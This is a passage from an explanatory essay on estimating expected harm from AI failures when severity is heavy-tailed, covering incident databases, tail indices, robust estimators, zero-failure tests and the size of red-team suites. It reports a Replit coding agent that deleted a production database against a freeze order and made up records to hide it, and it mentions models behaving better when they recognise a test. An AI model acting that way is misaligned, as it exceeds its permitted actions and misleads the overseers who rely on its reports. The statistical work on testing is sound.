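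Between these extremes the evidence is mixed. Clauset lists earthquakes, floods, forest fires, riots and terrorist attacks among the events whose sizes power laws describe well, though Newman excludes wildfires. A careful analyst would not assume a heavy or a light tail for a new kind of harm without looking at how that harm spreads.

The historical datasets also omit small events, so a tail index estimated from them applies only above a high threshold. Most AI failures are trivial by comparison. If their severity follows a power law at all, it may do so only in the far tail, among failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

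### What AI incidents show

Nobody has established a tail index for harm from AI systems. The public record consists mainly of databases built from news reports, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm in such databases as a lower bound. Reporters favor dramatic events, so slow or diffuse harms tend to go missing, and English-language news dominates. A rise in recorded incidents may reflect more press attention, more use of AI, or more harm per use.

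The entries are also hard to compare in size. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite reports, including one drawn from an OpenAI statement about its users. A few entries apparently account for nearly all the cases, and the total is uncertain by a factor of 11. A tail index fitted to these numbers would depend mostly on how editors had grouped cases into entries.

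The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes a version from June 2026 with 1,498 incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. The ratings are ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unspecified amount.

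A tail index depends on how much the loss grows from one level to the next, and that information is missing. About one incident in 150 reaches level 5 for financial harm. If each level meant ten times the loss of the level below, level 5 would be 10,000 times level 1, and the counts would imply a tail index of about 0.54 and an infinite mean. If each level meant only twice the loss of the level below, the same counts would imply an index of about 1.8 and a finite mean. Giudici and colleagues also calculate indices of "concentration", which are highest for environmental and infrastructure harms. These indices are not evidence of a heavy tail, because they measure how incidents bunch together across the rating levels, and most of the environmental ratings are at the bottom.

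Theory can explain why AI losses might be heavy-tailed, but it doesn't provide numbers. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system that does no damage until some fluctuating quantity, such as the intensity of attacks on it, crosses a critical threshold. In one version, losses are enormous just past the threshold and follow a power law for almost any pattern of fluctuation. In another, losses grow with the distance past the threshold and follow a power law only if the fluctuations have a power-law tail. The paper contains no data, and Perrier acknowledges that little data on AI risk exists.

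The most direct claim about AI losses comes from the insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that losses from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and insurers do little to control extreme risks. They estimate that reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. They say the worst incidents became more serious over the same years. In their 2022 example, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. For 2025, they cite a lawsuit in which a solar company alleges that false statements in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They expect larger losses from wrongful-death cases.

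If this is right, a falling failure rate gives false reassurance here. But the examples do not show that the tail has become heavier. If incidents double each year and α is 1.1, then by the n^(1/α) rule for the largest draw, the worst loss will typically grow by about 88% a year with no change in the distribution. The authors also chose the examples to illustrate their point and did not fit a distribution to losses. They admit that their estimate of incidents per use has problems too, since the data are noisy and cover only a few years.

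Their argument from market structure is stronger. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once. Even if each firm's loss were modest, their insurer would face a single very large event. Similarly, if somebody misused an AI system to start an epidemic, the death toll would follow the distribution of epidemic death tolls, even if the system's other failures were mild.

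Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Trout, the corresponding author, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work at the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. The paper calls on the industry to build a market for AI insurance, and a serious but controllable risk is a good reason to buy it. Other contributors come from universities, policy institutes, Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. The commercial interests are a reason to want loss data before accepting the warning, though they do not make it wrong.

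### The objection that harm is bounded

Harm has an upper limit, because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive and a fraud cannot take more money than exists. Any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean and variance. On this view, infinite-variance distributions are a mathematical curiosity, and the central limit theorem guarantees that average severity will stabilize as tests get larger.

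The premises are correct, and Cirillo and Taleb make the same point about wars. They write that if war casualties had an infinite mean, the end of humanity would be only a matter of time. A tester needs to know whether the limit is close enough to affect a sample of realistic size. The table uses Model B's severity distribution, with every failure above a given limit removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

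| Largest possible severity | Mean severity | Share of the mean above the typical largest of 1,000 failures | Failures needed for a standard error of 10% of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4% | 53 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 2% | 360 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 11% | 1,900 |
| 1 million | 8.2 | 38% | 450,000 |
| 8 billion | 9.9 | 48% | 1 billion |
| No limit | 11 | 53% | no finite number |

If one unit of harm is one life, a limit of 8 billion is roughly the whole human population. This limit lowers the mean severity only from 11 to about 9.9, and the unseen share of the mean after 1,000 failures only from 53% to 48%. The variance is now finite, as the objection says, but the standard deviation is about 32,000 units, or 3,200 times the mean. A tester would need a billion failures to bring the standard error down to 10% of the mean, and Model B would take a trillion uses to produce that many. The limit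 would start to show in the data only when the largest failure came near it, which would take tens of billions of failures.

The limit lowers Model B's expected harm from 0.011 to 0.0099 per use, just below Model A's 0.01.

When the tail index is below 1, as it appears to be for wars, an upper limit on harm makes the mean finite but also largely determines it. Under a power law with α = 0.62, doubling the limit raises the mean by about 30%, and more data from below the limit would not change that. An analyst who argues that the mean is finite because harm is bounded must therefore state the bound.

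### How Cirillo and Taleb handle the limit

Cirillo and Taleb developed a way to estimate the mean of a quantity that looks as if its mean were infinite but has a known upper limit. Let L be the smallest toll in the analysis, H the largest possible one, and Y the actual toll. They replace each toll with

φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformation barely changes tolls far below the upper limit H. With H at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, a toll of 137.5 million becomes about 139 million. Closer to the limit, 7 billion becomes more than 18 billion, and H itself becomes infinite. The transformed tolls have no upper limit, so a power-law tail can describe them. The analyst fits the tail, converts the result back to the original scale, and calculates the mean, which is now finite. Cirillo and Taleb call it the "shadow mean" because it is not visible in the data. Taleb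 recommends this method because a sample gives a much less noisy estimate of the tail index than of the mean.

For wars with a toll above 145,000, scaled to the 2015 population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million casualties, compared with an average of 17.7 million for the recorded conflicts. Across the thresholds tested, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the recorded average. Raising the upper limit H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased the shadow mean from 36.9 million to 40.4 million.

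For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, against a recorded average of 13.9 million. This correction is probably too small, because the scale parameter that gives 20.1 million describes all 72 epidemics. The scale parameter they fitted to epidemics above the threshold gives about 57 million in the same formula. If that parameter is the right one, the mean over all 72 is about 20 million, four times the recorded 4.9 million.

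Without an upper limit, the mean of Corral's lognormal is about 25 million deaths, but more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than were alive in 2020. Counting every toll above 7.7 billion as 7.7 billion lowers the mean to about 14 million, nearly three times the recorded average. The two sides disagree about the shape of the tail, but both models put expected deaths well above the recorded average.

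All these figures depend on the assumption that the fitted curve continues from the largest event on record to the limit. For the epidemic data, that means extending the curve to death tolls more than 50 times as large as any on record except the Black Death's, where there are no observations to check it against. The shadow mean is a better guide than the recorded average to what the record probably leaves out, but it is not precise.

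### When a limit does solve the problem

The objection holds when something enforces a low limit on harm. If no failure of Model B can cause more than 100 units of harm, a test of 360,000 uses would produce the 360 failures needed for a standard error of 10%. After 1,000 failures, the unseen share of the mean is only 2%. Mean severity falls to 4.1 and expected harm to about 0.004 per use, less than half of Model A's, so Model B, which has the lower failure rate, is also safer. This may be the case for an agent that handles refunds and cannot move more than $100 in total.

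The limit has to hold even when the system fails, and an instruction to the system does not ensure that. Trout and colleagues list an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite orders to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the loss. A spending cap in the payment software would be such a limit, because it works whatever the agent does.

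The limit also has to cover all the harm that one failure can cause. A cap of $100 per payment does not stop an agent from making 10,000 payments, and a cap on each customer's loss does not limit the total when one defect affects every customer. A maximum insurance payout limits the insurer's loss, but someone else bears the harm above that amount. A tendency towards smaller losses is not enough. Large civil wars tend to de-escalate, yet the Chinese civil war still killed more than a million people in battle after 1946.

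## Why confidence intervals and robust averages do not repair the estimate

If an analyst cannot point to an enforced limit on harm, confidence intervals and averages designed for heavy-tailed data do not repair the estimate. A confidence interval is supposed to show how far an estimate may be from the truth, but both are calculated from the failures in the test, and the missing harm comes from failures that did not occur there.

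### The usual interval

The usual 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is s/√n and s is the standard deviation of the observed cases. This works if the sample mean roughly follows a bell curve and s is close to the true standard deviation, but neither is true of Model B's severity.

Suppose a test finds ten failures of typical sizes: 8.1 units of harm, the level that one failure in ten exceeds; 4.3 units, the level that two in ten exceed; and so on down to 1 unit. The average is 2.6 units, the standard deviation s is 2.2, and the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 3.9, well below the true mean of 11. If an eleventh failure then causes 1,000 units of harm, the interval becomes −84 to 271, even though harm cannot be negative.

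A test without extreme failures gives an average and an s that are both too low, so the interval is narrow when the estimate is far below the true mean. For the interval to reach the true mean of 11, a test with ten failures in practice needs at least one of about 30 units or more. Only about 21% of such tests include one, so the "95%" interval contains the true mean only about a fifth of the time.

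Larger samples and lighter tails reduce the problem. In *Empirical-likelihood-based confidence interval for the mean with a heavy-tailed distribution*, Peng (2004) drew 500 samples of 1,000 values from each of several distributions and counted how often different kinds of 95% intervals contained the true mean. The table gives his results for the Fréchet distribution, which has a power-law tail.

| Tail index α | Usual interval | Subsample bootstrap | Peng's interval |
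|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 1.8 | 86.8% | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 98.0% | 96.8% |

Peng's interval fits a power law to the largest losses and assumes nothing about the shape of the rest. It does well here, but the heaviest tail he tested was α = 1.5, and the interval's upper end was occasionally very large. His main comparison also used each distribution's true parameters, which a real analyst would not know, to decide how many losses to count as the tail. At α = 2, other choices of that number made little difference.

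### The bootstrap

The bootstrap uses repeated resampling instead of the bell-curve assumption. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the observed cases, with replacement, and calculates its mean. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of these means is an estimate of the uncertainty.

A resampled mean cannot exceed the largest value in the original data. In the typical test of Model B, the largest failure is 8.1 units, so no resampled mean can reach the true mean of 11. About 48% of tests with ten failures contain no failure above 11 units, and in all of those tests an interval made from the middle 95% of the resampled means must miss the true mean.

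When losses have infinite variance, more data does not make the ordinary bootstrap reliable. K. B. Athreya proved in 1987 that the bootstrap is then inconsistent for the distribution of the sample mean, as *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) explains. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) describes this result as the bootstrap distribution remaining random however large the sample becomes. Two analysts with separate, enormous samples from the same loss distribution would still get differently shaped bootstrap distributions, because each depends on the few largest losses in its sample.

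Peng's "subsample bootstrap" draws far fewer cases than the original sample contains (37 instead of 1,000 for the results above), which restores the theoretical guarantee under mild conditions. But the resulting interval is symmetric, and its lower end was sometimes negative when α was 2 or less.

The ordinary bootstrap can also do badly when the variance is finite. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, compared several methods on simulated data of this kind. He reported how often a 5% test wrongly rejected the true mean, which is also how often a 95% interval misses it. One of his distributions draws 95% of its values from a narrow bell curve and 5% from a wide lognormal, which resembles a system with a rare, much worse kind of failure.

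| Distribution and sample size | Usual interval | Better of two bootstraps | Müller's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 2.5, 50 cases | 86.4% | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Pareto, α = 2.5, 500 cases | 92.1% | 93.6% | 95.9% |
| 95/5 mixture, 50 cases | 81.2% | 82.4% | 87.8% |
| 95/5 mixture, 500 cases | 90.4% | 92.3% | 96.8% |

A sample of 50 cases from the mixture includes, on average, only two or three from the wide component, and even Müller's 95% intervals then contain the true mean well under 95% of the time. His default method models the eight largest and eight smallest values separately, assuming roughly Pareto tails. It needs at least 50 observations, and Model B would take about 50,000 uses to produce 50 failures. It also requires a finite variance, which Model B's severity does not have.

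### Why an upper limit needs an assumption

Peng's and Müller's intervals improve on the usual one because they assume something about the tail. R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that an analyst must make some assumption of this kind.

If any system with an average loss of $1 per use also had a one-in-a-million chance of losing an additional $100 million on each use, its average loss would rise by 10^(−6) × 10^8 = $100. A test of 10,000 uses would include no such loss with a probability of (1 − 10^(−6))^10,000, or about 99%, and the tester would then see exactly the data that the original system would have produced.

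Suppose a method turns 10,000 observed losses into an upper limit on the mean, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time whatever the distribution. For the changed system, the limit must then be about $101 or more in at least 95% of tests. The two systems produce the same data in 99% of tests, so the limit must also be that high in at least 94% of tests of the original system, whose mean is $1. By the same reasoning, if the hidden loss is $100 trillion, the limit must exceed $100 million. Since the hidden loss can be as large as we like, the method must give an infinite limit at least 94% of the time, even for a system with no dangerous failures.

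Assuming that the variance and the maximum loss are finite does not help, because both are finite in the changed system. The analyst has to know a numerical upper bound on them. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) states the theorem in terms of testing. If a test of a claim about the mean has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting that the claim is false, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting the claim at random one time in 20.

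The simplest solution is a known maximum loss. After 10,000 uses without a loss above some level chosen in advance, such losses could still have a probability of about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. If no loss can exceed $100, they add at most about 3 cents to the average loss per use. If the only limit is the 8 billion people alive, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.4 million deaths per use, which is too high to be useful.

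A valid interval can rest on a weaker assumption, but the analyst cannot get that assumption from the data. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, construct an interval for distributions with a finite but unknown variance. The analyst must first state a minimum for, roughly, the share of the variance that comes from moderate values. Dividing this minimum by four doubles the length of the interval. They prove that no method can determine the right minimum from the sample, and that an interval that allows for rare extremes has to be long even when the system has none. Any published upper limit on expected harm therefore depends on an assumption about failures that did not occur in the test, and readers need to know that assumption.

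### Why a lower limit is possible

Because losses cannot be negative, a lower limit on the mean is possible without any assumption about the tail. A hidden one-in-a-million event can lower the mean by at most a millionth of its value, but a hidden one-in-a-million loss of $100 million raises the mean by $100.

Counting failures gives a crude lower limit on expected harm. Every failure of Model B causes at least 1 unit of harm, so its expected harm per use is at least its failure rate. Ten failures in 10,000 uses give a 95% lower limit of 0.054% on the failure rate, and therefore 0.00054 on expected harm per use. The true expected harm is 0.011, about 20 times that limit.

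A better method uses the sizes of the failures too. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the mean severity is above some value m. After each failure of severity x, his money is multiplied by x/m. If the true mean is m or less, this multiplier is at most 1 on average, so his expected final amount is at most $1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that he ends with $20 or more is then at most 1 in 20. If he ends with at least $20, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the mean is above m. In the typical test of Model B, he does so for values of m up to 1.52, so the mean severity is at least about 1.5 units.

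The gambler can also bet only a fraction t of his money each time, which multiplies his money by 1 − t + t·x/m instead. Zhu and Duchi prove that the analyst can choose the best t after seeing the data without invalidating the result, as other statisticians conjectured in 2003. An enormous failure does not harm the method, since it only makes the gambler richer and raises the lower limit.

There is no longer a lower limit if the analyst counts benefits as negative harm and the benefits have no known maximum. A medical system might, very rarely, prevent an epidemic, and a test could miss that as easily as it could miss a disaster. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the textbook form of the theorem, which covers outcomes with no limit in either direction. For such outcomes, no valid interval has finite length.

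When only harm is counted, a test can show that a system's expected harm is at least a certain level, but it cannot show that the expected harm is at most a certain level without further assumptions.

### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

Robust estimators are less sensitive than the plain average to single extreme values. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys the main ones. They are designed to be as accurate, up to a constant factor, as the plain average would be for bell-curve data with the same variance.

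The median-of-means estimator divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. One extreme value can spoil only one group, and the median is badly wrong only if about half of the groups are. The method's standard guarantee requires a finite variance, but the analyst does not need to know its value. For 95% confidence, the version in the survey uses 24 groups and guarantees an error of at most 9.8σ/√n, which is worse than the plain average's 4.5σ/√n. Median-of-means has the better guarantee when the analyst wants to be almost certain. If the allowed chance of being wrong is one in a million, its guarantee is 21σ/√n, compared with 1,000σ/√n for the plain average.

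When harms are skewed, an estimate can have a good guarantee of this kind and still be very misleading. In the earlier example, 999 failures out of 1,000 cost $1 and the remaining one costs $10,000, so the mean is about $11. If a tester divides 2,400 of these failures into 24 groups of 100, about 90% of groups contain no expensive failure and average exactly $1, so the median is almost certain to be $1. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows an error of about $63 because σ is $316. The plain average would be about $9 with two expensive failures in the data and $13.50 with three. Most testers with small samples underestimate the mean, and taking the median of 24 small samples makes an underestimate nearly certain.

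Olivier Catoni's estimator keeps extreme values but reduces their influence. The plain average is the value y at which the differences between the observations and y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator multiplies each difference by a scale factor, applies a function that grows only logarithmically, and finds the y at which the results add up to zero. A scaled difference of 1 counts as 0.9, and one of 1,000 counts as 13. The constant in the estimator's error guarantee is the best possible.

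The scale factor depends on the variance, so in its basic form the method requires the analyst to know the variance or an upper bound on it. In the example, an analyst who knew that σ was $316 would get reasonable estimates of about $8 with two expensive failures and about $12 with three. But someone who did not already know about the expensive failures would have no reason to choose $316, because a sample without any such failures has a standard deviation of zero.

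Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, removed this requirement. Their estimator achieves essentially the same accuracy for any distribution with a finite variance, even when the variance is unknown. But the error bound is a multiple of σ, so someone who does not know σ cannot tell how accurate the estimate is. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) confirms that intervals based on Catoni's method need a known bound on the variance or a similar quantity, because of the theorem of Bahadur and Savage.

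### The best rate when the variance is infinite

Model B's severity has an infinite variance, so these guarantees do not apply to it. Lugosi and Mendelson give a replacement, which they credit to work by Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi and by Devroye, Lerasle, Lugosi and Oliveira. Suppose that the average of |X − μ|^(1+a) is finite for some a between 0 and 1, where μ is the true mean. The error of the median-of-means estimator then shrinks at least as fast as

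n^(−a/(1+a)),

apart from a factor that depends on the confidence level. No estimator can guarantee a faster rate for every distribution that meets the condition.

For a Pareto distribution, 1 + a can be any number below the tail index α, so the exponent a/(1 + a) can be arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/α. The plain average's error already shrinks with that limiting exponent, so at α = 1.1, making the estimate ten times as precise still takes about 10^11 times as much data. Robust methods reduce the chance of a wildly high estimate, but they do not make the error shrink faster as data accumulate.

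The rate is a worst case over many distributions. An analyst who knows that severity follows a Pareto distribution can do better by estimating α and calculating the mean from it. But with ten failures, the estimate of α is so imprecise that it can easily fall below 1, which implies an infinite mean, even when the true α is 1.1.

### What trimming removes

The trimmed mean, the simplest robust estimator, discards a small fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. It can be as accurate as the other robust methods when the variance is finite, and Lugosi and Mendelson point out that it also protects against corrupted data. But when the values are harms, the discarded ones may contain most of what the analyst wants to measure. In a Pareto distribution, the worst fraction q of failures causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total harm. This is the formula for the unseen share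 with q in place of 1/n.

| Tail index α | Harm from the worst 5% of failures | From the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 76% | 66% |

Even with unlimited data, removing the worst 1% of Model B's failures would lower their average severity from 11 to 3.8 units. Expected harm would then appear to be 0.0038 per use, and Model B would seem much safer than Model A, whose expected harm is 0.01. The discarded cases are the ones that conditional value at risk, a measure of the worst outcomes, is designed to average.

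Lugosi and Mendelson analyze a gentler version that lowers extreme values to a cut-off instead of deleting them. Lowering the worst 1% of Model B's failures to the 99th percentile of failure severity would still remove about 60% of the mean.

Trimming is sensible when the extreme values are mistakes. For example, a tester may have entered a loss in yen as if it were in dollars, and removing that entry brings the average closer to the truth. Müller distinguishes this situation, which classical robust statistics was designed for, from one where the extreme values belong to the population under study. Hammouda and colleagues make the same point about insurance claims and financial losses: removing genuine extremes changes the quantity the analyst is estimating. An analyst should therefore check whether an extreme failure really happened before removing it, since its size alone does not justify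 removal.

### Error bars in AI evaluations

Published advice on error bars for AI evaluations mainly concerns scores. Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions next to each result. To compare two models on the same questions, he advises calculating the standard error of the question-by-question differences in their scores. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so this removes some of the noise. In his example, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a third. He also recommends working out in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

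Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary evaluations, because the central limit theorem applies to any score with a finite variance when there are many questions. This is sound advice for scores between 0 and 1. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models applied the formula for 0/1 marks to fractional scores, which Miller notes tends to make the intervals too wide. This errs on the safe side because 0/1 marks have the largest variance of any scores between 0 and 1 with the same mean. That limit does not apply to harm in dollars, so using the formula there could understate the uncertainty.

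*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist under which authors should explain how they calculated their error bars and what they assumed, such as normally distributed errors. If they have not verified normality, they should preferably report "2-sigma" error bars rather than claim 96% confidence. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. The last check is useful for harm data, because an interval like −84 to 271 shows that the bell-curve approximation has failed. But the interval from 1.2 to 3.9 was just as wrong and would pass this check.

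If the test cases are independent and represent real use, a confidence interval for the failure rate is valid however heavy the tail of severity is, because a failure counts as 1 whether it costs $1 or $1 billion. For ten failures in 10,000 uses, an exact binomial interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, which includes Model B's true rate of 0.1%. Multiplying both ends by the average severity of the ten failures would not give a valid interval for expected harm, because the calculation leaves out the error in that average.

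The usual formula becomes unreliable even for the rate when there are very few failures. Three failures in 10,000 uses give an interval that starts slightly below zero. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the system never fails.

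## What a test with no observed failures shows

Even when a test finds no failures, a short calculation gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate. A system that fails in a proportion p of uses gets through one test case without failing with probability 1 − p. It gets through n independent cases with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A system that fails in 1% of uses has a 37% chance of showing no failures in a test of 100 cases, but only a 0.5% chance in a test of 520.

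### The rule of three

To find the 95% upper limit, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is approximately

p = 3/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. It is accurate even for small tests. With 20 cases it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

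In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any series had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper limits on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend such an operation based on one series.

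The same arithmetic applies to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts that ask a language model for harmful output. If a model produces none, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%. At that limit, a billion uses with the same risk as the test prompts would produce about 5.7 million failures.

The 95% describes the test, though it is easily misread as the probability that the system's failure rate is below the limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. To conclude that the rate is 95% likely to be below the limit, an assessor also needs an opinion about the system from before the test.

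Tests with no observed failures are also poor at ranking systems. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failure, which is not enough to estimate a failure rate. With no failures from either the original model or the retrained one, the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.15% for both, so the researchers could not tell whether retraining had made failures rarer.

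### Severity and the size of the test

Suppose that one type of failure has a mean severity of S. Its expected harm per use is p × S, so keeping that below some level h requires p < h/S. By the rule of three, the number of clean test cases needed to show this is about

n = 3S/h.

The test must therefore grow in proportion to severity. The table takes one cent per use as the acceptable expected harm.

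| Mean cost of a failure | Clean cases needed to show less than 1 cent per use | Expected harm per use that 0 failures in 520 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30,000 | $0.57 |
| $10,000 | 3 million | $57 |
| $1 million | 300 million | $5,700 |
| $1 billion | 300 billion | $5.7 million |

The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57% in every row of the last column, so a report that gave only this limit would look equally reassuring whether a failure cost $100 or $1 billion.

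The calculation needs the mean severity of the failures in question, which for a heavy tail is well above the threshold that defines them. Suppose a tester looks for failures above 1,000 units of harm in Model B, whose failures have a tail index of 1.1. A test of 10,000 uses has a 99.5% chance of finding none, and the upper limit on their rate is then 3 in 10,000. Their mean severity is 11,000 units, so they could contribute up to 3.3 units of expected harm per use. This limit is 300 times Model B's entire expected harm of 0.011 per use, and calculating it still requires the tester to know the tail index.

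According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so even at that rate about 33,000 people would die annually. If a crash did a hundredth as much harm, a rate 100 times higher would be equally acceptable, and 2.75 million miles without one would be enough.

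### How far a clean test should change an assessor's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches clean tests through the likelihood ratio. The assessor considers two possibilities. Either the system fails at an unacceptable rate p_u, or it fails at a lower, acceptable rate p_s, which is half of p_u in most of Kaur's examples. The likelihood ratio compares the chances of a clean test in the two cases:

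Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after the test. A value near 1 means the test gave almost no evidence. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so an assessor who began with a 50% probability that the system is unacceptable should lower it only to about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, and the probability falls to about 7%.

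Let r be the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, and let τ be the largest Λ that the assessor would count as good evidence. When failures are rare, the test needs about ln(1/τ)/(p_u(1 − r)) prompts. Turning this around gives the lowest unacceptable rate that a test of affordable size N can address:

p_min ≈ ln(1/τ)/(N(1 − r)).

For a test of 100,000 independent prompts, with r and τ both at 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 uses. Below this rate, even a test with no failures cannot halve the odds that the system is unacceptable. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because the true rates are disputed and largely unmeasured. The boundary also depends on what counts as a failure. A stricter judge who flags borderline answers raises the failure rate and can make a category testable, but the added failures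 are presumably milder, and the absence of milder failures is weaker evidence about severe ones.

Severity enters this argument through τ. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. An assessor who starts from even odds and wants to minimize expected loss should release the system only if Λ is at most 1/L. If L is 100, the test needs 915 prompts with no failures for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

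These numbers depend on the logarithm of L, so raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases them by only half. Under the formula 3S/h, ten times the severity requires ten times the cases, whereas Kaur's calculation holds the unacceptable rate fixed. If each failure becomes ten times as harmful, a tenth as many failures do the same damage, so the unacceptable rate should fall tenfold and the test should grow tenfold.

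Kaur also compares a clean test with one that finds a single failure. With 520 prompts, the clean result is stronger evidence if the unacceptable rate is above about 0.13%, and the single failure is stronger if it is below. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, for example, a system with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also points towards the safer system, though less strongly than a clean test. A reproducible failure does show that the system can produce the harmful output, which a clean test does not rule out.

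The likelihood ratio applies to tests by skilled attackers as well as to fixed lists of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, at an unacceptable failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would still succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but also against 85% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds by only a third.

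A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt in response to the last answer. To measure the 90%, testers must run the campaign on a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. If a model recognizes a test and behaves better during it, the failed attack would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

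Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company with some stake in the finding that skilled attacks can be worth thousands of fixed prompts. The mathematics is standard, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it.

### Eight test suites

Kaur used these formulas to assess eight widely used test suites, which have 250 to 2,100 items. The table shows how often a system with a given failure rate would pass a test of each size with no failures.

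| True failure rate | 520 prompts (AdvBench) | 2,100 prompts (the largest suite) | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Model B fails in 1 use in 1,000, so a tester who runs 520 cases would most likely see no failures. Model A fails in 1 use in 100, so the same test would almost always show at least one failure, and about five on average. A tester who compared the two results would prefer Model B, even though its expected harm is 10% higher.

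The suites are also too small for many comparisons of failure rates. In Kaur's simulations, where the failure rate fell by half from 1% to 0.5%, the suites detected the improvement between 14.9% and 59.3% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

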